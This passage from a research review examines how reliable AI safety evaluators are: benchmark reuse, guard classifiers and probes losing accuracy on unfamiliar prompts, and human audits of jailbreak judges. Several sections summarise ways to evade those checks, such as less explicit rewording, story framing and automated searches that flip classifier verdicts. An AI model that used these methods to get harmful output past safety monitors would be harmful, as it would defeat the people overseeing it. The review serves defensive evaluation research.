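Overfitting to a reused test set is easiest when there are only two classes, and safety evaluators usually have only two, harmful and harmless. Feldman and colleagues also suggest measuring a test's size by the number of items that are still hard to classify. For an evaluator with a near-perfect score, that could be 20 items out of 300.

The sets are also small. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses 313 requests from StrongREJECT and 2,000 from another common set, WildJailbreak, both well below the 10,000 the Kaggle study recommends. If a team tests 30 versions of an evaluator on 300 items, and all are 97% accurate with independent errors, luck alone will make the best score about 1.8 points too high, the same as the average gain on RTE.

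An error of that size would barely have affected the CIFAR-10 rankings, where accuracies ranged from 83% to 98%. It could easily reorder a leaderboard whose top evaluators all score between 97% and 99%. Most of the evidence that rankings remain valid after a test set is reused comes from models whose scores were much further apart, so it gives little support to a ranking on a saturated safety test.

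Similar errors may give some protection, because many evaluators start from the same few language models and learn from overlapping data. But evaluators can still differ on the items that matter. The strictest and most lenient evaluators that Wan and colleagues compared must have agreed on at least 90% of responses, mostly because both passed the harmless ones. Yet the strictest flagged about four times as many responses as the most lenient.

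It is also hard for developers to keep reacting only to clear gains when scores are near the maximum. On a test with a few hundred items, most of the remaining possible gains are within sampling error, so developers must either ignore them or risk reacting to noise.

A fresh test set from the same source does not measure how well an evaluator resists attackers. The photographs in the new ImageNet set were chosen without regard to what any classifier got wrong, whereas someone attacking a chat model can keep trying inputs until one gets past the evaluator. An evaluator could score 97% on both the old test and the fresh one, with no overfitting, and still fail on most of the inputs that attackers find. Guard classifiers lose accuracy on unfamiliar prompts even without this kind of search.

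No direct replication of a jailbreak set appears to exist, so nobody knows how much reuse contributes to the high scores on these sets. *SSP-Bench* (2026) comes closest, comparing how models rank on static safety tests and on newly generated ones. It attributes differences in ranking to the way the benchmark was built if they appear only for certain types of behaviour, and to weaknesses in particular models if they appear across all types. But newly generated tests don't repeat the steps that produced the original set, so they can differ from it in difficulty and content.

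For a true replication, researchers would need to write new requests to the original instructions and have people check that they are as harmful and as hard to judge as the old ones. Models that predate the set's publication could serve as a control, as they did for GSM1k. Researchers would also need to create new disguised prompts, because companies may have patched their models against the published ones.

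The size of the original set would still limit how small a fall evaluators could detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 97% to 95%, they would need about 1,500 independent items in each of the old and new sets. If the old set has only 300, they could not reliably detect a fall of less than about three points, however many new items they added.

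## Safety classifiers tested on unfamiliar data

A guard classifier in a product receives prompts from sources that its developers never sampled. Researchers have simulated this by keeping whole datasets out of a classifier's training data, or by writing new kinds of prompts. Scores in these tests have fallen by 1 to 57 points. Changes in source, task or difficulty can also lower scores this much, so a large fall doesn't prove that a classifier memorised its benchmark.

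### Holding out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 public datasets into one of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts are plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text such as an email to take control of an AI system that reads it. The harmless prompts include office emails and everyday questions.

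When a language model processes a prompt, it computes lists of numbers called activations. Fomin took the activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of each prompt and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on them. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. It takes little computation to run because the language model has already computed the activations.

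Fomin measured the probe by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The AUC is also the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

In ordinary cross-validation, the researcher splits all the prompts at random into five parts, trains the probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. The probe's AUC was 0.996, which means it put about one pair in 250 in the wrong order. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher trains the probe on every dataset except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912, which means about one pair in 11 was in the wrong order.

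Fomin found gaps on all four language models he compared, from 8.0 points on Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 on the small Qwen-3.5-2B. Six of the datasets come with their own test prompts, which allows a comparison of accuracy on Llama (the two columns use different samples of each dataset):

| Dataset | Accuracy when the probe trained on the same dataset | Accuracy when the whole dataset was held out |
|---|---|---|
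| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (mixed attacks) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (mixed attacks) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The overall AUC of 0.912 may exaggerate the loss a little, because it pools scores from a different probe for each held-out dataset, and those scores may not be on the same scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. But the probes could also rank examples poorly within a single dataset. On BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in emails, code and tables, the AUC was only 0.655.

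### Recognising the source instead of the attack

Mosscap prompts are all malicious, and Enron emails are all harmless. Every Mosscap prompt also starts with the same paragraph, which tells the model to guard a secret password. A random split puts about 8,000 Mosscap prompts and 8,000 emails in the training data, so the classifier can learn that the password paragraph means "malicious" and that the layout of an office email means "harmless". The test prompts come from the same two sources, so this rule classifies them all correctly without any knowledge of attacks. A classifier using it would also flag a harmless question that followed the password paragraph, and pass an attack hidden in an office email. When a researcher holds Mosscap out of the training data, the classifier has never seen the password paragraph and has to rely on something else.

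Eleven of the 17 datasets in Fomin's main results (he merged two of the 18) contain only malicious or only benign prompts, and two more are over 90% malicious. Suppose a program identified each prompt's source perfectly and used the share of malicious prompts in that source as the prompt's score. By Fomin's counts, it would label about 90% of the collection correctly and have an AUC of about 0.97, but it would be useless on an unseen source.

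Random splits are also easy because prompts from one source can be nearly identical. *The AI Safety Illusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that over 70% of the requests in AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, have a similarity score above 0.9 with another request, and that more than 11% are near-duplicates.

Fomin checked whether the activations reveal which dataset a prompt came from. He used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. Ideally, each feature matches one concept. A classifier trained on these features identified the correct dataset 96.6% of the time. Next he took the 50 features with the largest weights in the attack classifier and retrained that classifier with each dataset left out in turn. He counted a feature as dependent on a particular dataset if its weight ever fell below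 half its original value. This applied to 28% of the top features on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The Llama figure rises from 14% to 56% as the cut-off rises from 0.3 to 0.7 of the original weight.

These measurements show that source shortcuts were available, but not that they caused the gap. Deleting the 14 dependent features on Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that they explain the gap. Accuracy also fell by 12.5 points across five datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, so the problem is not limited to datasets with a single class.

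Another possible cause is that holding out a dataset can remove a kind of attack from the training data. Mosscap was the collection's main source of password extraction, so without it the probe lost both the familiar paragraph and nearly all its examples of the attack. Fomin's results for plain harmful requests, which come from AdvBench and HarmBench, show how large this effect can be. The probe caught 71.1% of these requests on average when he held out one of the two datasets, and 44.6% when he held out both.

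Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, changed the attack types between training and testing but kept the data source the same. Akhi generated 5,441 prompts from templates and placed harmful and harmless instructions in the same positions, so that position would not reveal the label. A classifier scored 100% on a random split, where 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. It scored 75.5% when three attack types were left out of training. It caught every attack of the types it had trained on, but only 18% of attacks disguised by encoding.

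Adding just 24 attacks of the two main missing types to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining ones from 66.7% to 96.5%. But because all 24 added examples were malicious, the classifier also learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of attack. Its accuracy on a separate set of harmless encoded prompts dropped from 92% to 9%. This is the Mosscap problem on a small scale, and a test set without harmless encoded prompts would not have revealed it.

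Fomin tried seven ways to make his classifiers rely less on the source, including training the classifier against a second one that tried to identify the dataset, giving small datasets more weight, and deleting the dependent features on Gemma. The best raised the held-out score by 0.7 points. The worst removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset and lowered the score by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The result varied widely, with a gain of 21 points on one set of injections and a loss of 34 on another. Information about the source seems to overlap with information about the attack, so removing the first damages the second.

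Differences in format also cause problems in products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes for detecting cyberattack requests failed to generalise from short inputs to long ones. Training on long inputs helped, but getting similar results that way cost more than ten times as much.

### Guard classifiers on public and new prompts

Fomin knew what was in his classifiers' training data because he trained them himself, but outsiders who test a company's guard classifier usually don't have that information. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public guard classifiers on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts placed a request in a plausible setting, such as academic research or a company security review.

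Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest fall, 6.5 points. Young suggests the large falls may be due to contamination or overfitting to public benchmarks, though he accepts his data can't prove contamination.

About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a classifier that rarely flags anything will score lower on the new set even if it is no worse at recognising harm. The last column below estimates how far each score would have fallen if the classifier's accuracy on harmful prompts and its accuracy on harmless prompts had each stayed the same.

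| Guard classifier | Public prompts | New prompts | Fall | Fall expected from the class mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 points | 3 points |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 points | 4 points |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 points | 3 points |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 points | 20 points |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 points | 24 points |
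| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 points | 5 points |

The mix explains nearly all of Llama Guard's fall but very little of Qwen3Guard's. Llama Guard caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and somewhere between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so there is no sign that it got worse. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but at most 36% of the harmful new ones, a difference much too large for sampling error.

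A classifier can perform consistently across both sets and still be inaccurate. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones. A program that flagged everything would score 93% on the new set, so classifiers that flag more readily have an advantage there. The two classifiers that scored highest on the new prompts also produced the most false positives.

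Contamination is only one possible explanation for Qwen3Guard's loss of recall. The new prompts are less explicit, and Young acknowledges that he may have favoured styles of attack that he expected to work. Some of the labels are also debatable. Young's two annotators agreed closely (with a kappa of 0.89), but they may have applied a different standard from the classifier's developers. One example of an attack is a question about how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. Another is a customer's plea for a late refund after a death in the family. A classifier built to find dangerous content could reasonably allow both.

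The wording of the classifiers' own instructions is a less likely cause. Young tried seven versions, and Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy changed by only one point, although ShieldGemma 2B's changed by 21 points.

Fomin's results also show that accuracy can fall sharply without contamination. No malicious prompt appeared in more than one of his datasets, so a probe could not have trained on copies of the held-out attacks, yet its accuracy fell by 20 points on Mosscap and 25 on Jayavibhav. Qwen3Guard may have trained on the public test prompts, on other prompts in the same style, or on neither. Whichever is true, a company choosing a guard classifier could not have used its 91% on those public prompts to predict how well it would recognise less explicit requests. The cause does matter for repairing the benchmark, because new prompts in the old style would fix contamination but still let classifiers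 rely on a shortcut based on style.

### A fall from a perfect score to zero

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report an even larger fall, for a detector they used as a comparison. They measured it by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An open attack detector from the company Protect AI had an F1 score of 1.000 on 50 prompts that Neves and colleagues had generated with a language model, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. F1 is 1 if the detector catches every attack without a false positive, and 0 if it catches none. Neves and colleagues present the second score as evidence of memorisation.

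The 50 prompts include injections and jailbreaks, while the 200 from JailbreakBench are 100 plain harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, with no attack wrapped around them. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes the detector as a tool for finding prompt injections in English and says it "does not detect jailbreak attacks". Plain harmful requests contain no injected instructions, so a detector that worked perfectly as intended would flag none of them and score zero. Fomin's results fit this explanation, since the same detector flagged 0% of plain harmful requests in his collection but 100% of password-extraction attempts.

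The zero for Protect AI's detector also depends on the threshold. Neves and colleagues describe their figures as the best F1 across a range of thresholds. But with a low enough threshold, a detector would flag everything and score 0.667 on a set that is half harmful, so their range can't have gone that low for this detector.

The score of GuardNet, Neves and colleagues' own system, fell from 0.92 on the 50 prompts to 0.714 on JailbreakBench, only slightly above the score for flagging everything. It wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues had tuned GuardNet's threshold on the 50 prompts and disclosed that some information about those prompts might have leaked into training. The drop could therefore come from tuning, leakage, the change of task, or all three.

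Tests on actual injections are more useful for judging Protect AI's detector. Protect AI reports that the detector was 99.93% accurate on its evaluation set and 95.25% accurate on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not used for training. Akhi found that the detector was 93.6% accurate on the new template-based set, but caught only 22 of the 60 injections in another public set, written by hand. The detector may well have a serious weakness on unfamiliar injections, and those 60 prompts are better evidence of it than the zero is.

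### Refusals when the wording is less explicit

A target model's refusals could also depend on familiar wording. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench contain an unusual amount of openly incriminating language, which real attackers would rarely use. If models learn to refuse mainly in response to such language, a high refusal rate on these sets is weak evidence of how they would respond to requests that avoid it.

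*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models from at least 11 companies on harmful requests from a standard benchmark and on versions that a language model had rewritten to be less explicit but have the same goal. Three language models, including the one that did the rewriting, judged the responses by majority vote. The attack success rate was 3.84% for the original requests and between 37% and 65% for the rewritten ones, depending on the type of rewriting. Anthropic's models had the lowest rate on the rewritten requests, 16.7%, and Moonshot AI's had the largest increase, 72.5 percentage points.

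Each rewritten request has an original with the same harmful goal, so differences in subject or class balance can't explain the increase. That makes the comparison cleaner than Young's. But the rewriting also gave the models an extra task, so wording may not be the only cause.

The judges could also have made more mistakes on the new responses. Their false-positive rate on responses to the original requests can hardly have been above 4%, or the measured success rate would have been higher, but it may be different for responses in an unfamiliar style. Judge errors could explain the whole increase only if the judges flagged about half of all harmless responses. Smaller errors could still matter for the companies with the lowest rates, and measuring them would require human labels on responses from attacked models.

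### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies can show how much of a fall in a classifier's score came from contamination, source shortcuts or difficulty, because more than one of these factors changed at once. A researcher could separate them by comparing scores on four test sets, each differing from the previous one in a single respect. The scores below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

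| Test set | What changes from the set above | Example score |
|---|---|---|
| Published items | | 97% |
| New items in the same style | The classifier cannot have seen them | 96% |
| New items in another style | Format, length and typical phrasing | 85% |
| Harder items in that other style | Difficulty for people | 70% |

In this example, contamination and adaptive overfitting together account for one point, source shortcuts for 11 and difficulty for 15. If the score had dropped to 85% on new items in the same style and stayed at 85% on items in the other style, the cause would be contamination or overfitting.

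All four sets would need the same mix of harm types and the same share of harmless items, and the first three would need the same difficulty. To match difficulty, the researcher could have people label the items without seeing any classifier's verdicts, then compare how long they took and how often they disagreed on each set. Even careful matching can fail, as the image-benchmark replications showed, so classifiers that predate the published items would again be a useful control.

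Each style also needs harmless items that resemble the harmful ones. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary instructions, and the probes were more than 98% accurate on data from the same sources. The researchers then had a language model replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When the researchers rephrased the same innocent requests in a different structure, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had learned the structure of the requests at least as much as the harm in them.

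A developer who controls the training data can test for contamination more directly by training one copy of a classifier with the published items and one without. If both copies score 97% on those items, including them in training did not change the score.

The experiment doesn't have to be very large. A researcher needs about 330 independent items in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 97% to 92%. Measuring recall and false positives separately would take about 330 harmful and 330 harmless items in each set, or about 2,600 items across the four sets.

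## Human audits of evaluators on attacked models

Two studies from 2026 checked evaluators against human labels on responses to jailbreaks and reached almost opposite results. Mu found that the best of six evaluators agreed with people on at least 92% of responses. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found that four evaluators did only slightly better than guessing. Both results can be right, because the studies chose which responses to label in very different ways.

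### Six evaluators on two labelled sets

Mu used two existing sets. JailbreakQR contains 400 responses that Chu and colleagues labelled to test JADES. They are a random sample of what four models wrote in reply to five jailbreak methods, refusals included. JailMeter-Eva contains 330 GPT-4o mini responses that Huang and colleagues labelled to test JailMeter. Huang and colleagues removed every response with a stock refusal phrase because those are trivial for most evaluators. People judged 73 of the 330 to be successful jailbreaks.

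Five of the six evaluators need a general-purpose language model to do the judging. Mu ran all five on the same one, an uncensored version of Qwen, so that differences in score would come from the methods. The sixth, HarmBench, has its own trained classifier.

JADES had the highest accuracy on both sets, with 92.3% on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on JailMeter-Eva. StrongREJECT came second with 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench came third. JailbreakBench's evaluator scored 85.5% on JailMeter-Eva, only 7.6 points above the 77.9% that a program would score there by never flagging anything. About a third of the evaluator's flags were wrong.

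JADES judged 11 more responses correctly than StrongREJECT on JailbreakQR and seven more on JailMeter-Eva. The probability of a gap of 11 or more arising by chance is about 24% if the two evaluators made none of the same mistakes, and about 0.1% if StrongREJECT repeated all of JADES's mistakes and added its own. JADES led on both sets, which makes luck a less likely explanation, and a rival evaluator's developers built one of them.

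Huang and colleagues reported an accuracy of 97.27% for JailMeter on JailMeter-Eva, but it must have scored below JADES's 95.2% in Mu's test.

### Why JADES fell from 98.5% to 92.3%

JADES also scored lower in Mu's rerun on its own dataset, JailbreakQR. Chu and colleagues reported agreement on 394 of 400 responses (98.5%), while the rerun found agreement on 369.

One likely cause is the underlying model. Chu and colleagues ran JADES on GPT-4o at a temperature of 0, which makes its output as predictable as possible. Mu's Qwen model ran at a temperature of 1, so some of its verdicts might change from run to run. Chu and colleagues had already tried other models for every step except splitting the request into sub-questions. The resulting verdicts matched GPT-4o's 97% of the time with GPT-4o mini, 93% with DeepSeek-V3 and only 61% with GPT-4.1. These percentages are converted from their reported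 scores, which equal twice the agreement rate minus 1.

If those figures apply to the same 400 responses, JADES would agree with people between 91.5% and 94.5% of the time when running on DeepSeek-V3. Mu's 92.3% is within that range. GPT-4.1 did poorly for a different reason. It often refused to process the harmful text, which is why Mu chose an uncensored model. A published accuracy for JADES therefore applies only when JADES runs on the model that was tested.

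The labels may also have changed. Chu and colleagues counted 255 of the 400 responses as fully or partly successful jailbreaks. Mu also counted partial successes, but Mu's percentages for JADES imply a total of about 211. This gap of about 44 labels is larger than the 25 responses that separate the two scores, so it could matter more than the change of model. TrustAIRLab's *JailbreakQR* (2025), the page that hosts the data, describes the release as preliminary, which may explain the mismatch.

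Souly and colleagues released two versions of StrongREJECT: a rubric and a smaller model trained to give the score directly. Mu tested the rubric. Chu and colleagues tested the trained model on JailbreakQR and found that it flagged every successful jailbreak, but also about 36% of the failed ones.

### A test made from one evaluator's flags

Schwinn and colleagues ran five kinds of attack on four open models, ranging in size from Gemma-3-1B to Qwen-3-32B, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People labelled only the responses that StrongREJECT's trained scorer had flagged as harmful, on a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Responses rated 3 or higher counted as harmful, even if their instructions would not work.

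The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people through the company Labelbox to label the other 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with the labellers on harmful or harmless in 95% of cases.

Of the 6,642 responses StrongREJECT flagged, people judged 1,437 (22%) harmful and 5,205 harmless, so 78% of its flags were false. The paper swaps the two percentages.

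To compare other evaluators, Schwinn and colleagues then drew 2,746 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack. An evaluator that repeated StrongREJECT's verdicts would be right only about the harmful half, and would score exactly 50%.

This would happen even to an evaluator that is usually right. Suppose a study collects 10,000 responses, 200 of them harmful. StrongREJECT flags 190 of the harmful ones and 7% of the 9,800 harmless ones, or 686. It agrees with people on 93% of all the responses, about as often as its rubric version did on JailMeter-Eva. Yet only 22% of its flags are correct, because so few of the responses are harmful. If the researchers keep the 190 harmful responses it flagged and draw 190 of the harmless ones it flagged, its accuracy on the resulting set is 50%.

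Other evaluators could still score well above 50% despite this selection. One with the same error rates as StrongREJECT but unrelated mistakes would wrongly flag only 7% of the 190 harmless responses and score 94%. To score 57.5%, an evaluator with the same recall would have to repeat 80% of StrongREJECT's false positives. The near-chance scores that Schwinn and colleagues found are therefore evidence that evaluators share StrongREJECT's mistakes or miss much of the harm it catches.

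Huang and colleagues also filtered JailMeter-Eva with an evaluator, phrase matching, and again 22% of the remaining responses were harmful. Phrase matching would score only 22% on this set, but JADES scored 95.2%. Other evaluators can easily correct phrase matching's mistakes, but a trained scorer's mistakes seem much harder to correct. Nobody knows whether JADES could correct them, because Schwinn and colleagues did not test it. The only evaluator that both they and Mu tested was HarmBench's classifier.

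### The case for labelling only flags

Schwinn and colleagues chose this design to save labeling effort. Most attack attempts obviously fail, and one of their attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, so a random sample would have consisted almost entirely of refusals. The design also suits their question, because an attack success rate counts flagged responses. If most flags are false, the rate is badly inflated, however well the evaluator handles refusals.

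Schwinn and colleagues also checked whether the evaluators had used the wrong threshold. JailJudge, an evaluator by Liu and colleagues, gives each response a score, so they could calculate its AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, its AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is guessing, so a different threshold would not have fixed the problem.

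This answers the objection about thresholds but not the one about selection. An evaluator that scores much like StrongREJECT would give nearly all of these responses similarly high scores. Its AUC could be far higher on a random sample that included all the obvious refusals.

The design also doesn't measure the harm that StrongREJECT missed. A researcher can label mostly difficult responses and still estimate the overall rates by sampling from every range of scores and weighting the results. For *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that use images, a person labelled 250 responses, including extra ones that scored just above or below the judge's threshold. The judge agreed with the person on only 80% of this deliberately hard batch. When each range was weighted by its share of all responses, replacing the judge's labels with human ones changed the success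 rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 points and did not change the order of the main results.

Even this method works poorly when harm is rare. In the example above, StrongREJECT passed 9,124 responses. If a researcher labelled 300 of them and found no harm, up to about 1% of the 9,124 could still be harmful. That would be about 91 responses, in addition to the 190 that StrongREJECT caught.

### Differences by attack, target model and topic

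Human audits of evaluators are usually much smaller than this. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) validated a GPT-4 judge on 100 responses, where it agreed with the majority verdict of three experts 92% of the time and had a false-positive rate of 4.8%. That rate appears to be three errors in 62 harmless responses, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 13%. A small sample also cannot show whether the error rate stays the same when the attack, the target model or the topic changes.

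Schwinn and colleagues found that an evaluator's accuracy varies with the attack, the attacked model and the type of harm, and varies greatly between individual requests. HarmBench's classifier was 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to undisguised requests and 58% accurate on Gemma 27B's. These responses were among the hardest to judge for Llama but considerably easier for Gemma, so an evaluator's accuracy on one attack may not carry over to another model. Smaller models' responses were slightly harder to judge overall.

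The figures for individual combinations of model and attack are rough. The balanced set has 20 combinations with about 137 responses each, so each figure has a margin of error of about eight points.

*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, provides independent evidence that an evaluator's agreement with people depends on the target model. Llama Guard agreed with people on 79% of responses from Qwen3-8B and 93% from Llama 3.1 8B. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, differed far more, at 0.12 for Qwen and 0.83 for Llama 3.1. Qwen's kappa is low because chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement on its responses.

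A change unrelated to attacks can raise the measured attack success rate. *Measuring Watermarking under Jailbreaking* (2026) tested watermarks, which slightly alter a model's word choice so that software can later recognise its text. Watermarking raised the attack success rate under an automated judge, but often without a matching rise in harm as scored by StrongREJECT or human readers.

The Best-of-N attack fell from first place to last when Schwinn and colleagues corrected for precision. It makes many attempts with small random variations and keeps the response that an evaluator rates most harmful. The response with the highest score may be the evaluator's worst mistake, even though the attack's designers did not set out to fool evaluators.

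However, the correction may underestimate Best-of-N's success rate. Multiplying the success rate by precision treats each request as if it had one flagged response, but Best-of-N can produce many. If 10% of flags were correct and the errors were independent, a request with 20 flags would have an 88% chance of being a real success, compared with 10% for a request with one flag. Best-of-N's last-place ranking applies to the usual practice of stopping at the first flag.

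Schwinn and colleagues also found that human ratings of harm did not rise as attacks went through more rounds of optimisation. They acknowledge that their filter probably contributed to this. It removed early attempts that the model refused, so the early responses the labellers saw were already unusually harmful.

### Missed harm and changes of style

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both false positives and false negatives on the 596 responses that Mazeika and colleagues used to validate HarmBench's classifier. Three people had labelled each response, and about 45% were harmful by majority vote. Gao compared the classifier with three small open models given written instructions. The last column below shows the attack success rate implied by each evaluator's flags, calculated from its precision and recall.

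| Evaluator | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 90.1% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 77.2% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 62.1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 57.1% | 3% |

The measured success rate on identical responses ranged from 3% to 53%, depending on the evaluator. Correcting for precision works well for the classifier, lowering its rate from 53% to 44%. The same correction barely changes Qwen2.5 7B's rate of 8%, because the problem there is that it misses harmful responses, and correcting for precision only removes false alarms.

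These recall figures are a poor guide to how stronger judges would perform. The three models are small, Gao did not tune their instructions, and the classifier had an advantage because it was tested on its own validation set. Mu's results with a newer, larger model show that a prompted judge can do much better.

Gao next added harmless framing around responses that each evaluator had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful text unchanged. At least one of four framings reversed 57% to 100% of the prompted models' verdicts, although the 100% comes from only 16 responses. The figure was 3.4% for HarmBench's classifier, but an automated search with access to the classifier's weights reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. Two people then checked 80 of the responses whose verdicts had been reversed. They disagreed on five, but after settling those disagreements, they still judged all 80 harmful. In two of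 the five, a refusal sentence at the start of the response had misled one of the people as well.

Style can also change a verdict when nobody is trying to fool the evaluator. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) took 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from JailbreakBench and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news and as stories. A person labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels agreed at least 99% of the time.

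The evaluators were slightly more accurate on responses written as bullet points, but three of the four missed more harm in responses written like stories. HarmBench's classifier missed six of the 50 harmful responses in their original form and 18 in story form. ShieldGemma went from 25 misses to 35, and WildGuard from one to six. Llama Guard 3 missed no more but wrongly flagged three more harmless responses, which could be chance. Many jailbreaks ask for fiction or role-play, so real attacks will often produce the style in which these evaluators miss the most harmful responses.

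In another test, Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after each response. WildGuard, which was the most accurate evaluator on the original responses, at 93%, then missed all 50 harmful ones.

HarmBench's classifier appears in all four studies, so its results show how much the choice of responses matters:

| Responses with human labels | Accuracy of HarmBench's classifier |
|---|---|
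| HarmBench's own validation set | 90% |
| JailbreakQR | 88% |
| 100 responses from JailbreakBench | 83% |
| The same 100, rewritten as stories | 75% |
| StrongREJECT's flags on Gemma 27B, undisguised requests | 58% |
| StrongREJECT's flags on Llama-3.1-8B, undisguised requests | 45% |

Part of the variation between rows comes from their different mixes of harmful and harmless responses, and much of it probably reflects how many easy cases each set includes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a tool for testing prompted judges with small edits, similarly found that none of its four judges was reliable on all four benchmarks. Changes to formatting or length could alter their scores even when the meaning stayed the same.

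### Why a panel of evaluators may not help

Researchers often combine several evaluators in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. When Schwinn and colleagues averaged the scores of their four evaluators, the average still had no clear relationship to the human ratings. They also measured how strongly the four agreed on each response:

agreement = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

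Here *p* is the share of evaluators that flag the response. A unanimous panel of four scores 1, a three-to-one split scores about 0.19, and an even split scores 0. On several requests the evaluators were almost unanimous and mostly wrong, so their agreement was not a reliable sign of accuracy.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures this problem on other tasks. It uses the formula given earlier for grouped test items to calculate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. Nine judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39 were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of those errors came from a shared tendency to overuse one label.

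Choosing more varied judges may not solve this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families, instructions or training runs did not remove their shared errors.

Panels can still be useful. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a panel of three evaluators agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 jailbreak attempts, under a strict definition of success that required a relevant and specific answer. The researchers then relabelled every disagreement without seeing the earlier verdicts, but this could not catch mistakes that the panel and the person shared. The agreement rate also doesn't show that three evaluators did better than one would have.

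More precise instructions can also make evaluators agree. *GuidedBench* provides separate guidelines for each harmful question, which reduced the variance between evaluators by at least 76%. Lower variance makes results from different studies easier to compare, but evaluators that follow the same flawed guideline will make the same mistake.

Human reviewers may also need clearer instructions. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses. Their reliability was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 on its two component scores, legitimization and enablement. A single reviewer then labelled the rest of the 859 responses. All 859 came from only 15 seed requests, a narrow basis for calibrating an evaluator if accuracy varies between requests as much as Schwinn and colleagues found.

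### ReliableBench and JudgeStressTest

Schwinn and colleagues released two new test sets. One of them, ReliableBench, is for testing target models and contains only requests on which evaluators are relatively trustworthy. To build it, they ranked their 100 HarmBench requests by the average accuracy of the four evaluators and kept the top 41. Average accuracy rose to 70%, from a baseline the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

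Some of that rise is probably luck, because the same labels were used to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. If the ranking used the balanced set, each request had about 27 responses on average. Even if all 100 requests were equally hard to judge, the top 41 would look about 5 to 9 points better than average, depending on how often the evaluators made the same errors. Schwinn and colleagues showed that the pattern holds across models and attacks, but new responses to the 41 requests would be a better test.

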